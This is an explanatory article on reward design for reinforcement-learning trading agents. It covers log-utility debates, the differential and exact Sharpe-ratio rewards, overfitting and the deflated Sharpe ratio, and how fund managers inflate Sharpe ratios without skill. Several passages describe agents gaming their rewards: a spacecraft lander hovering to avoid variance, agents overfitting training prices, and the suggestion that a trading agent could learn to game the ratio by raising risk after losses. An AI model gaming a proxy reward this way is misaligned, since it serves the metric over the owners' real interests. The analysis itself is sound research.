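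Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics. In another reprint, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), he concedes that the log player will almost certainly beat him in a long enough game, but says he acts "to meet my own tastes for risk". *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that a free choice of utility can justify reckless behaviour. The square-root player does accept a lot of risk for no typical growth, but a very rich person staking a small part of their fortune might reasonably want that.

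A strategy that is better in the long run can also take many rounds to pull ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes this point about risky investments, and the same is true of the coin game. After 100 rounds, a player using the Kelly stake has a 62 percent chance of being ahead of one who stakes half as much on the same tosses. It takes about 3,500 rounds for that chance to reach 95 percent.

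A Kelly player can lose heavily even after many favourable bets. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports 1,000 simulated games of 700 bets, in which every bet had an expected profit of 14 percent of the stake. Players began with $1,000. With the full Kelly stake, the median result was $17,269, the worst was $18, and 87 percent of players finished ahead. With half the stake, the median was $8,043, the worst was $145, and 95 percent finished ahead. Ziemba defends Kelly's method but agrees that Samuelson's objections are correct in theory.

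Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, give an example in which maximising growth seems plainly wrong. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Option A divides their wealth by 1,000 each round. Option B multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000. Option A has the higher expected log growth because the logarithm of the disaster is so negative, but almost everyone would choose B. The numbers are artificial, but an agent with a log reward would give up a near-certain fortune to avoid a tiny chance of near-total loss.

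Doctor and colleagues also deny that expected utility assumes ergodicity, since it can apply to a choice made only once. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard ergodicity economics as the older growth criterion with a new justification. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, argues that it has produced few testable predictions.

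Its defenders point to an experiment, described by Peters, in which 18 people each made 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums and 312 between gambles for fixed percentages of their wealth. They all became more cautious when the gambles compounded, and *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that their choices shifted from roughly linear to roughly logarithmic utility. *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) cites such experiments as a success for the theory.

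Doctor and colleagues offer another explanation for the caution. People may have been unsure of the odds, because only ten randomly chosen rounds counted towards each payment and compounding gambles are harder to assess. Either way, people's behaviour doesn't settle how a designer should want an agent to bet.

### Choosing a reward for compounding wealth

Kelly and Peters are right that a reward should reflect how gains accumulate. If an agent manages one account and reinvests everything over many rounds, the simple return is a poor reward and the log return is a much better default. The case for the log return depends on reinvestment. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife allows him a dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should maximise his expected winnings each week, so the simple return is the right reward for an agent in his position.

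Simple returns also make more sense when several agents share their money. Suppose three agents toss separate coins, betting everything on each toss, then pool their wealth and divide it equally after each round. Their wealth typically grows by 1.6 percent a round, whereas each agent alone would typically lose 5 percent a round. A firm with many independent traders is closer to this case than a saver with one account is, but traders who all hold the same shares are in effect betting on a single coin.

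Samuelson and his successors are right that the designer still has to choose an attitude to risk. For any of the four utilities in the table, the designer can reward the agent at each step with the change in utility, u(W_t) − u(W_{t−1}), and these changes add up to the final utility minus the starting one. The practical advantage of the logarithm is that its change depends only on the latest return, so the agent doesn't need to know its wealth. Some other attitudes to risk can't be expressed as a sum of rewards.

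Uncertainty about the odds is a further reason to bet less than the Kelly stake. If the coin lands heads 45 percent of the time instead of 50, the best stake falls from 25 percent of wealth to 2.5 percent, and an agent that keeps staking 25 percent loses 0.5 percent a round. Staking 12.5 percent gives up a quarter of the growth if the coin is fair, but reduces the loss to 0.1 percent a round if it lands heads 45 percent of the time.

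## Turning the Sharpe ratio into a step-by-step reward

Daily log returns add up to the log return of the whole run. The Sharpe ratio can't be split into daily rewards this way, because the effect of one day's return on the ratio depends on the returns on the other days.

Suppose a trader's first two returns are 1 and 3 percent. With a risk-free rate of zero, the Sharpe ratio is 2, and a third return of 2 percent raises it to 2.4. If the first two returns are 0.4 and 0.6 percent instead, the ratio starts at 5, and a third return of 2 percent lowers it to 1.4.

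Théate and Ernst avoided this problem by training their stock trader on daily returns. Other researchers have turned the Sharpe ratio into daily rewards, first approximately and later exactly.

### The differential Sharpe ratio

The approximate version dates from the late 1990s. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, describe a trader that keeps a running average A of its returns and a running average B of its squared returns. After each new return R, both averages move a small fraction η of the way towards the latest figure:

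A_new = A + η(R − A)

B_new = B + η(R² − B)

With η = 0.01, the latest return has a weight of 1 percent, and older returns fade from the averages over roughly 100 steps. The variance of the returns is the mean square minus the square of the mean, so the running standard deviation is σ = √(B − A²) and the running Sharpe ratio is

S = A / √(B − A²)

The reward D is the rate at which S changes as η rises from zero, which makes the new ratio approximately S + ηD. The new return changes the numerator A by η(R − A). It also changes the variance by about η[(R² − B) − 2A(R − A)]. Combining the two effects with the rules of calculus gives the differential Sharpe ratio:

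D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

The first term in the brackets rewards a return above the running average. When A is positive, the second term penalises a squared return above its own average. The formula becomes easier to read if z = (R − A)/σ stands for the number of standard deviations by which the return exceeds the average:

D = z − ½S(z² − 1)

When the ratio so far is close to zero, the reward is close to z. The higher the ratio, the larger the penalty for an unusual return in either direction.

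### Penalised gains and rewarded losses

For positive A, the reward rises with the return until R = B/A and then falls. Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, derives this peak and calls the penalty on larger gains counter-intuitive, since few investors regard a large gain as a risk. With a running mean A of 0.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent, B is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so the peak is at a gain of 2.5 percent.

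The formula behaves very differently when A is negative. The table gives the reward for the same five returns after a winning spell and after a losing one, with a standard deviation of 1 percent in both cases.

| Today's return | Reward after a winning spell (A = +0.5%) | Reward after a losing spell (A = −0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | −12.81 | +0.31 |
| −2.5% | −5.00 | −1.25 |
| 0% | −0.31 | +0.31 |
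| +2.5% | +1.25 | +5.00 |
| +5% | −0.31 | +12.81 |

After the winning spell, a gain of 5 percent earns no more reward than a return of zero, and a gain of 6 percent earns the same reward as a loss of 1 percent. After the losing spell, the formula is convex in the return (its graph curves upwards), so the agent gets a higher average reward by gambling. A coin toss between gaining and losing 3 percent has an average reward of 2.56, while a certain return of zero has a reward of 0.31. Even a loss of 5 percent earns more reward than a loss of 2.5 percent, because when the mean return is negative, a larger standard deviation brings the Sharpe ratio closer to zero.

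The Sharpe ratio itself causes these effects, not the approximation. If a trader with a positive average return adds one more return to the record, the exact ratio is also highest when that return is B/A.

The peak lies 1/S standard deviations above the mean return, where S is the Sharpe ratio. A stock with a mean daily return of 0.05 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent has a daily ratio of 0.05, which puts the peak at a one-day gain of about 20 percent. Most stock traders will never see a gain that large. The penalty matters more for an agent with a very high ratio, for example because it has memorised its training data or earns a steady income by selling options.

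Similar penalties can also produce unintended behavior outside finance. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* describes an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft, with a reward equal to its total score minus the variance of its rewards. Landing successfully brings one large reward and crashing brings one large penalty, so both increase the variance. The agent instead stayed in the air until the episode ended.

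### A reward that depends on the past

A gain of 5 percent can produce a reward of −0.31 or 12.81, depending on the averages A and B. If the agent can't observe them, its reward isn't Markovian. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026; first presented at a 2023 workshop), Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues trained agents to divide money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500. Each agent observed its current holdings, the last 60 days of index returns and three measures of market volatility, but not A or B, which averaged its own returns over about a year.

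The reward also changes scale during a run. Sood and colleagues started both averages at zero, so the running standard deviation was tiny at first. With their η of 1/252, an agent that gains 1 percent on each of its first two days receives a reward of about 8 for the second gain. Once the averages have settled at values that give a mean return of 0.05 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent, the reward for the same gain is about 1.

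Another problem appears in long runs. If a strategy's results stay steady, z averages zero and z² averages one, so the differential Sharpe ratio averages zero, however good the strategy is. It rewards raising the running ratio but not keeping it high. This did little harm to Moody and Saffell's trader, because their learning method considered only the immediate effect of each return and treated A and B as constants. Sood and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which gave their agents an effective horizon of only about ten days, and A and B hardly move in that time. An agent with a much longer horizon would have less incentive to seek a high ratio.

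A recent variant makes this worse. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses the differential Sharpe ratio to train agents on NASDAQ 100 stocks and adds a penalty whenever the drawdown deepens. Its formula, z − ½Sz², omits the constant term +½S. The omission doesn't change which return is best on a single day, but it makes the average reward in a steady run about −½S. A strategy with a higher Sharpe ratio therefore receives less reward in the long run, before any drawdown penalty.

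### The first experiments

Moody and Saffell tested the differential ratio on monthly data from 1950 to 1994. Each month, the trader either held the S&P 500 or sold it short and earned interest on Treasury bills. Its inputs were 84 financial and economic series and its own previous position. After each month of training data, the learning algorithm calculated how small changes to the trader's network would have affected the differential ratio, then adjusted the network in the direction that would have raised it.

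Moody and Saffell retrained the trader every year on the previous 20 years of data and tested it on the next year, which gave 25 test years from 1970 to 1994. They trained 30 networks from different starting points and combined their votes to choose each position. For comparison, they trained ten networks with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. Each change of position cost 0.5 percent.

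| Strategy, 1970–1994 | Sharpe ratio | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning with the differential ratio | 0.83 | 5,860% |
| Q-learning | 0.63 | 3,359% |
| Buy and hold | 0.34 | 1,348% |

The profit figures come from Saffell's thesis. Both trained systems sold short before the worst losses of 1974 and 1987, which accounts for much of their advantage over buying and holding. The result is stronger than most in this field because the test lasted 25 years, which reduces the standard error of a Sharpe ratio to about 0.2. However, the experiment compared learning methods, not rewards. The better system was also far simpler, with 17 adjustable numbers to the Q-learning system's 1,052, so it could memorise less of the past.

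Saffell cites earlier work by Moody and others on artificial prices, in which traders rewarded with the differential Sharpe ratio had more consistent results than traders rewarded for profit. Liu and Yang's results show that this advantage doesn't always hold in real markets.

Saffell also tried to remove the penalty on large gains by using the downside deviation ratio, which divides the mean return by the square root of the average squared loss, counting gains as zero. Saffell trained 100 traders on the Sharpe ratio and 100 on the downside ratio, using artificial prices with lopsided returns. Each group did better on the ratio used to train it, and the downside group's worst drawdowns were about half as large as the Sharpe group's. A trader trained on the downside ratio earned 15 percent a year trading pounds against dollars over six months of 1996, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.3. Saffell warns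 that the prices quoted in the data were not necessarily tradable.

### The exact reward and its extra state

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid the approximation. After each step, they calculate the Sharpe ratio of all the returns so far and pay the agent the change since the previous step:

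reward at step t = S(r₁, …, rₜ) − S(r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

In the sum of these rewards, every ratio except the last cancels out. Portfolio A from the first table of Sharpe ratios, with returns of +2, 0, +2 and 0 percent, has a ratio of 1.00 after two days, 1.41 after three and 1.00 after four. If the undefined ratio on the first day counts as zero, the rewards are 0, +1.00, +0.41 and −0.41. They add up to 1.00, the Sharpe ratio of the whole run.

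Nägele and colleagues make this reward Markovian by adding three numbers to the state: the mean return so far, the mean squared return so far and the number of steps. This technique, called state augmentation, adds a summary of the past to what the agent observes. The three numbers and the next return are enough to calculate the next reward, so the agent doesn't need its full history.

A two-step game shows why the agent needs this information. The first reward is +1 or −1 on a coin toss. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays +1 with a 90 percent chance and −2 otherwise. It aims to maximise the smaller of the two rewards. After +1 it should gamble, because the safe choice would lower the minimum to 0 for certain. After −1 it should play safe, because winning can't raise the minimum and losing would lower it. This policy averages −0.15. An agent that can't remember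 the first reward can average at best −0.2, by always gambling. An earlier method that ignores the first reward always plays safe and averages −0.5.

Nägele and colleagues prove that with the augmented state, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected value of the original objective for every policy. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore work on the problem unchanged. The same method handles the maximum, minimum and product of a series of rewards. In a spacecraft-landing task, they used it to penalise the highest speed during the flight. Their agents found better compromises between speed and landing score than agents penalised for the square of the speed at every step.

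Each new return moves a plain average over n returns 1/(n + 1) of the way towards that return, so the exact reward is approximately D/(n + 1), with A and B now being the plain averages. A return one standard deviation above the mean adds about 0.1 to the ratio after ten days but only about 0.001 after a thousand. Moody and Saffell's version replaces this shrinking weight with a constant one, so recent returns always matter more than older ones.

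### A test on 11 sector indices

Nägele and colleagues compared the two rewards on a portfolio task designed by Sood and colleagues, with data from 2006 to 2021. They trained five agents on five years of data, chose the best one using the next year, and tested it on the year after that. Moving this window forward one year at a time gave ten tests. They repeated the whole procedure with five sets of agents.

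| Average Sharpe ratio | Differential reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Selection year | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test year | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between the sets of agents. The exact reward gave a clear advantage in training but none on new data. Nägele and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, in which an agent learns accidental details of its training data. They expect the exact reward to do better if agents can be trained in realistic market simulators, which could supply as many new price histories as they need.

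A training ratio of 13 shows severe overfitting. If the figures are annual, as their size suggests, the agents with the differential reward had a daily ratio of about 0.66 in training. Their reward therefore peaked at only 1.5 standard deviations above their average return, so the formula penalised extra gains on many of their best training days. On the test data, the daily ratio was about 0.03 and the peak was too far above the average to matter.

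In practice, the exact reward may also have failed to match the final ratio, because the rewards add up to that ratio only without discounting. Nägele and colleagues took their settings from Sood and colleagues, who used a discount factor of 0.9. If Nägele and colleagues kept that value, a change in the ratio 20 days ahead counted for only 12 percent of its size, and the agent was not maximising the ratio for the whole period.

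### Predicting the mean and variance

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* leaves the daily returns and the state unchanged. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a network estimates the sum of future rewards, using the fact that the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the following state. In this method, the network instead predicts the number, mean and variance of the returns still to come. Simple formulas update all three when a return is added, and dividing the mean by the square root of the variance gives the Sharpe ratio. The agent then favours actions that raise this predicted ratio.

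On the 11 sector indices, agents trained this way had an average test ratio of 1.12, against 0.48 for the exact reward of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 for the differential reward. The results varied widely between the five random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 respectively. The lead of 0.64 over the exact reward is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

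The method's objective also differs from the Sharpe ratio of the whole period. Its agent judges a decision by the returns still to come, so halfway through a year it tries to maximise the ratio of the remaining months. Whether a risky trade would raise the full-year ratio also depends on the returns from the first half, which the agent's state doesn't record.

Three research groups have tested the differential reward on these indices, and their results vary more than those for different rewards within any one study. Sood and colleagues reported an average test ratio of 1.17, Nägele and colleagues 0.53, and *Recursive Reward Aggregation* 0.29. Their procedures differed; for example, Sood and colleagues used the best agent from each window as the starting point for the next. A designer who changes the reward and sees the ratio rise by half a point therefore can't assume that the new reward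 caused the increase.

### One run or many runs

"Maximise the Sharpe ratio" can mean at least two things when chance affects the result. Nägele and colleagues calculate the ratio for each run and maximise the average. A designer could instead pool the returns from all runs and calculate one ratio.

Suppose strategy X has an equal chance of a good year, when daily returns average 0.3 percent, or a bad year, when they average −0.1 percent. The standard deviation is 0.1 percent in both kinds of year, so the daily ratio is either 3 or −1 and averages 1. Strategy Y's daily returns average 0.1 percent every year with a standard deviation of 0.125 percent, for a ratio of 0.8. X ranks higher if the ratio is calculated for each run and then averaged.

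When the designer pools the returns from many years, the difference between good and bad years counts as risk. X still has a mean of 0.1 percent, but its standard deviation rises to 0.22 percent and its ratio falls to 0.45. Y's ratio stays at 0.8. Both strategies earn the same on average, but X loses money in half of all years. Most savers would therefore prefer Y, but an agent trained on the average ratio of single runs would choose X.

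The order of averaging causes a related problem for other objectives. If two coin tosses each pay 0 or 10, the larger of the two payments averages 7.5, but the larger of the two average payments is 5. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* notes that its version of the PPO algorithm effectively optimises the second kind of quantity, in which averaging comes first, and leaves the other to future work. The difference could be serious for the Sharpe ratio, because averaging each day's return over chance outcomes before computing the ratio removes much of the variation that the standard deviation is supposed to measure.

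### Why a better formula didn't help on new data

The exact reward removes the gap between the daily rewards and the Sharpe ratio of the training data. But the designers want a high ratio on future data, and the training ratio is only a proxy for that. An agent that optimises the training ratio harder can exploit more of the chance patterns in the training data.

Sood and colleagues trained each agent for 7.5 million steps on five years of prices, or about 1,260 trading days, so each agent replayed the same history about 6,000 times. A reward that follows the historical Sharpe ratio more closely can't give the agent more information about the future than those 1,260 days contain.

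Choosing the best agent added a second source of error. In the experiment by Nägele and colleagues, the average ratio fell from about 1.4 in the selection years to about 0.5 in the test years. Different market conditions can't explain much of the drop, because the selection years (2011 to 2020) and the test years (2012 to 2021) had nine of their ten years in common. The training data were a year older by the test year, which may have hurt performance. But the agents also looked better in the selection year because the researchers had picked them for their results that year.

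This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. A measured Sharpe ratio combines skill and luck, so the highest measured ratio tends to come with good luck that won't last. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1. The best of five independent agents with no skill will therefore have a measured ratio of about 1.2 on average. Agents that invest in the same indices are far from independent, so the effect was probably smaller here.

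### The best of many backtests

A backtest applies a trading strategy to past prices. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for the habit of running many backtests and reporting the best. Their method first estimates how high the best ratio would be if none of the N strategies had any skill:

expected best ≈ s × [0.423 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))]

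Here s is the standard deviation of the measured ratios across the strategies, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent strategies, none with any skill, on two years of daily data. Then s is about 0.71 and the expression in brackets is 2.53, so the best strategy should have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 by luck alone. With 1,000 strategies, the figure is 2.3.

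The researcher then compares the best strategy with this benchmark instead of with zero. Suppose the best of the 100 strategies has a ratio of 2.0. If the researcher had tested only that strategy, its ratio would be 2.8 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to 99.8 percent confidence that the strategy has some skill. Against the benchmark of 1.8, it is only 0.3 standard errors ahead, and the confidence falls to 62 percent, which is the deflated Sharpe ratio. To reach 95 percent, the best strategy would need a measured ratio of about 3. The full formula also adjusts for lopsided returns and frequent extreme ones, which make a measured ratio less reliable.

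The correction requires an honest count of the trials, which is difficult in reinforcement learning. Researchers try different networks, discount factors, rewards, random seeds and stopping points, and many of the resulting agents behave alike, so 100 trials may amount to only ten independent ones. Saffell tried four network sizes for the Q-learning trader and reported the results of the one that did best on the test data. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* compares five learning algorithms under two models of trading costs, with and without an automatic search for better settings, which makes 20 combinations, not counting the settings tried in each search.

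Using the Sharpe ratio only to choose between versions of an agent leaves the same problem. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* rewards its trading agent with the log return of its portfolio minus that of the stock. The agent can't affect the stock's price, so the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best. It makes learning easier, because an agent that holds the stock earns zero every day instead of a reward that fluctuates with the market. The agent also needs no running averages. But because the designers chose the version with the best validation Sharpe ratio, that ratio still overstated how well the agent was likely to do next.

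## Fund managers who raise their Sharpe ratio without skill

A trading agent that knew the exact probability of every future market outcome could not overfit, and it could find the strategy with the highest possible Sharpe ratio. Its owner might still be unhappy with that strategy, because the ratio is only a proxy for what investors want. Economists have studied this problem in human fund managers, who can raise their Sharpe ratio without any ability to predict prices.

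### Selling the best and worst outcomes

A simple example is a market with only three kinds of year and an interest rate of zero. For each kind, investors can buy a contract that pays $1 if that kind of year occurs and nothing otherwise.

| | Crash | Normal year | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Price of the $1 contract | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| Return on the stock index | −20% | 0% | +20% |
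| Return on the manager's fund | −26% | +4% | +14% |

The crash contract costs twice its average payout because people pay extra for insurance. The boom contract costs less than its average payout because an extra dollar is worth less to people in good times.

The manager puts $100 in the index, sells six crash contracts and six boom contracts for a total of $2.40, and spends the money on four normal-year contracts. The fund returns 4 percent on average, the same as the index, but its standard deviation is 11 percent instead of 12. The Sharpe ratio therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.37, although the fund loses more than the index in a crash and gains less in a boom.

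Selling the boom contracts reduces the standard deviation, which counts gains far above the average as risk. Selling the crash contracts increases the standard deviation, but on average they bring in twice what they pay out.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, derive the best strategy of this kind for any market. If an outcome has probability p and its $1 contract costs q (leaving interest aside), the best fund's return above the risk-free rate is

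x = m + (m / S²)(1 − q/p)

where m is the average of x and S is the highest possible Sharpe ratio, given by

S² = (sum of q²/p over all outcomes) − 1

For the three-year market, S² is 0.133, so the manager's fund already has the highest possible ratio. The fund does worst in the outcomes whose contracts cost most relative to their probability. These are usually the outcomes investors fear most.

Real managers can approximate this strategy with ordinary options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy the index at a fixed price, called the strike. A manager who owns the index and sells a call collects a payment now and gives up gains above the strike. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell the index at the strike, so the seller insures the buyer against a fall below that price.

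Goetzmann and colleagues consider an index with an average return of 15 percent a year, a volatility of 15 percent and an interest rate of 5 percent, all continuously compounded. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.631. Selling 0.843 calls per share of the index, with a strike 1 percent above today's price, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling 2.58 puts with a strike 12 percent below today's price and 0.77 calls with a strike 12 percent above it instead raises the ratio to 0.743. With every possible option available, the maximum is 0.748.

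The next table shows what an investor would earn over a year at the option prices in this example.

| Change in the index | Fund that sells calls | Fund that sells puts and calls |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | −25% | −75% |
| −20% | −14% | −38% |
| −10% | −3% | −6% |
| 0% | +7% | +5% |
| +10% | +10% | +15% |
| +20% | +12% | +19% |
| +40% | +15% | +24% |

Both funds have a higher Sharpe ratio than the index but a lower average return. The index returns 16.2 percent on average, the fund that sells calls returns 9.5 percent, and the fund that sells both returns 14.0 percent. The fund that sells both loses money in about 11 percent of years, compared with about 18 percent for the index. Its worst losses come when the index falls by more than 20 percent, which happens in fewer than one year in a hundred, so an investor could hold the fund for decades without seeing them.

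### How much options add in practice

These gains depend on measuring returns once a year. With monthly returns, Goetzmann and colleagues calculate that the highest achievable ratio is only about 1 percent above the index's own, compared with 19 percent for annual returns. The index rarely moves far in a month, so there are fewer extreme outcomes to sell.

Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, also find that fairly priced options add little to the Sharpe ratio. It would take thousands of monthly observations to show statistically that a fund trading these options had beaten its benchmark. In practice, selling calls on the S&P 500 has produced much stronger results. Guasoni and colleagues explain that a seller can do well when option prices imply more volatility than the index turns out to have.

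In that case, the manager earns a real profit for taking on risks that other people want to avoid. An investor who understands those risks may be happy to take them. But an investor can't tell from the Sharpe ratio whether a fund's steady returns come from good forecasts or from selling insurance against a crash.

A short record makes this harder to judge. In the three-year market, the manager's fund has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.37, but over a typical run of years without a crash it appears to be 1.56, compared with 0.71 for the index. A five-year record has a 59 percent chance of containing no crash.

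### The Integral affair

Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate their argument with Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund firm run by Conrad Seghers. They cite a February 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that Integral boasted of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry" in 1998. Seghers reportedly said that he could guarantee profits of 1 to 2 percent a month in flat or rising markets, and that investors would lose money only if the stocks behind the options fell by more than 30 percent. This sounds like a strategy of selling puts. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million by investing with Integral.

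In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Conrad P Seghers* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld a jury's finding that Seghers had committed securities fraud, so Integral isn't a clean example of option selling. Seghers had promoted the funds as low-risk investments with steady growth. The funds collapsed after September 11, 2001, and investors learned that their holdings would be down by more than 90 percent at market prices.

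The fraud concerned the values Seghers reported. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, he overstated the funds' assets by 13 to 77 percent in almost every month from June 2000 to September 2001. For the first six of those months, more than 90 percent of the assets were in cash or money market funds. The later losses included more than $10 million from trading options on the Nasdaq 100.

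Integral's accounting method could also have raised its Sharpe ratio. According to the appeals court, the firm valued its contracts by assuming that market prices would stay the same until the contracts expired, then spread the expected gain or loss over the remaining months. This smooths reported returns and so lowers their standard deviation, even if the fund's real risk is unchanged.

In a more recent case with larger losses, the SEC (2025) obtained final judgments in June 2025 against the fund manager LJM, which agreed to settle charges that it had misled investors about risk in funds that lost more than $1 billion. The charges covered the risks of LJM's options strategies (Vedder Price, *SEC Settles Charges Against Fund Advisers and Portfolio Managers for Alleged Misrepresentations*, 2025).

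### A perfect stock picker who scores 4.26

The Sharpe ratio can also undervalue an excellent strategy. Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who always knows which companies in each industry will outperform their rivals over the next year, but not which industries will do best. Each year, the analyst buys the better half of the companies in each industry and sells the worse half short.

On American company data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy made money in every industry in every year. Spread equally across industries, it earned an average of 64 percent a year, with annual returns ranging from 46 to 101 percent. Its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26, and in the group that includes utilities it was 2.54.

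The ratio is so low because the gains varied from year to year. If the analyst gave away everything above 46 percent each year, the standard deviation would be zero and the ratio infinite, but the investors would be much poorer.

Goetzmann and colleagues suggest judging ordinary stock-holding strategies on a scale from about −5 to +5. The overfitted agents' training ratio of 13 on the sector indices was far above that range.

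### A manager with a six-month horizon

An investor and a manager can both care about the Sharpe ratio but prefer different strategies because they measure it over different periods. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) gives an example with four quarters. In each quarter, a stock has a 60 percent chance of rising 10 percent and a 40 percent chance of falling 10 percent. Cash earns nothing.

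The investor wants the highest Sharpe ratio for the whole year. The manager reports results every six months, so he maximises the ratio for each half of the year separately. Both aim for an average gain of 2 percent a quarter with as little variance as possible, borrowing if necessary.

The stock's average quarterly return is 2 percent and its standard deviation is 9.8 percent, so its quarterly ratio s is 0.204. The best possible ratio over n quarters is

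Sₙ = √((1 + s²)ⁿ − 1)

This gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.292 for six months and 0.4212 for a year. A manager who achieves 0.292 in each half of the year has a one-year ratio of only 0.4027.

Both strategies take more risk after a loss. The one-year strategy starts with 109 percent of the portfolio in the stock. It reduces this to 79 percent after a first-quarter gain or raises it to 147 percent after a first-quarter loss. After three losses in a row, it holds 314 percent, mostly with borrowed money. The six-month strategy starts at 103 percent, moves to 75 percent after a gain or 138 percent after a loss, and returns to 103 percent at midyear.

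The next table compares the two strategies with holding the stock. All three have an average gain of 8.2 percent over the year. Wealth is shown as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Strategy | One-year Sharpe ratio | Wealth after four gains | Wealth after four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the stock | 0.394 | 1.46 | 0.66 |
| Maximise the six-month ratio twice | 0.403 | 1.41 | 0.60 |
| Maximise the one-year ratio | 0.421 | 1.32 | 0.41 |

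The strategy with the highest ratio does worst in both these extreme cases, like a fund that sells puts and calls. Cvitanić and colleagues point out that a manager can copy such option positions by trading the underlying assets and taking more risk after poor results. So banning options would not be enough to prevent this gaming. A trading agent that can vary the size of its positions could also learn to do this.

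Maximising the Sharpe ratio over short periods lowers the ratio over the investor's full horizon, and the loss grows as that horizon lengthens. Cvitanić and colleagues simulate a market with an interest rate of 3 percent and a stock that returns 10 percent a year on average with a volatility of 20 percent. They compare a manager who maximises the ratio every quarter with one who maximises it over the full horizon. When both target a return of 10 percent a year, the long-horizon manager's ratio is up to 6 percent higher after one year and more than 40 percent higher after five. For targets between 6 and 14 percent, the gap is 4 to 8 percent after one year and 26 to 68 percent after five.

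The difference can be much larger when high returns tend to follow low ones. In one such market, the best one-year ratio was 0.095, but the manager who maximised the ratio every quarter reached only 0.042.

These figures measure the harm to an investor who wants the highest long-run Sharpe ratio. The four-quarter example gives a reason to doubt that most investors want this, since the one-year strategy can lose 59 percent of their money in a year when holding the stock would lose 34 percent.

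### More risk after a bad start

Goetzmann and colleagues derive how a manager should respond to past results if the only aim is a high ratio for the full record. Let a be the average return so far above the risk-free rate, H the Sharpe ratio so far, and S the best ratio the manager can achieve from now on. If a is positive, the manager should aim for an average future return, again above the risk-free rate, of

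a × (1 + 1/H²) / (1 + 1/S²)

Suppose S is 0.6 and past returns had a standard deviation of 15 percent. A manager who has averaged 14 percent should aim for 8 percent from now on, with a standard deviation of about 13 percent. One who has averaged 2 percent should aim for 30 percent, with a standard deviation of about 50 percent. If the past average is negative, the ratio keeps rising with the amount borrowed, although most of the increase comes well before borrowing becomes extreme. The differential Sharpe ratio creates a similar incentive to gamble after a losing spell.

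Some evidence suggests that real managers behave this way. Cvitanić and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Brown, Harlow and Starks, which covered American growth funds from 1980 to 1991. Among funds with below-median returns in the first half of the year, 55 percent had an above-median increase in risk in the second half. When Cvitanić and colleagues simulated 3,000 funds that maximised their one-year Sharpe ratio, the figure was 60 to 67 percent, depending on the target return.

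This doesn't prove that the Sharpe ratio caused the behaviour. Brown and colleagues thought that funds were competing to attract new investors, which also gives funds that have fallen behind a reason to gamble. Later studies by Busse and by Qiu, using other data, cast doubt on whether the pattern exists.

### A measure that resists manipulation

In 2007, Goetzmann and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*. The formula appears in Maillard's *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (2017). For n periods, each lasting Δt years, with returns rₜ and risk-free rates fₜ, the measure is

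Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ (1/n) × Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1−ρ) ]

The number ρ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The formula compares each period's return with the risk-free rate, applies a power utility function to the result, and averages over all periods. The logarithm and the factor in front turn this average into an annual rate. An investor with that ρ would be as happy with the fund's returns as with a guaranteed return of Θ above the risk-free rate.

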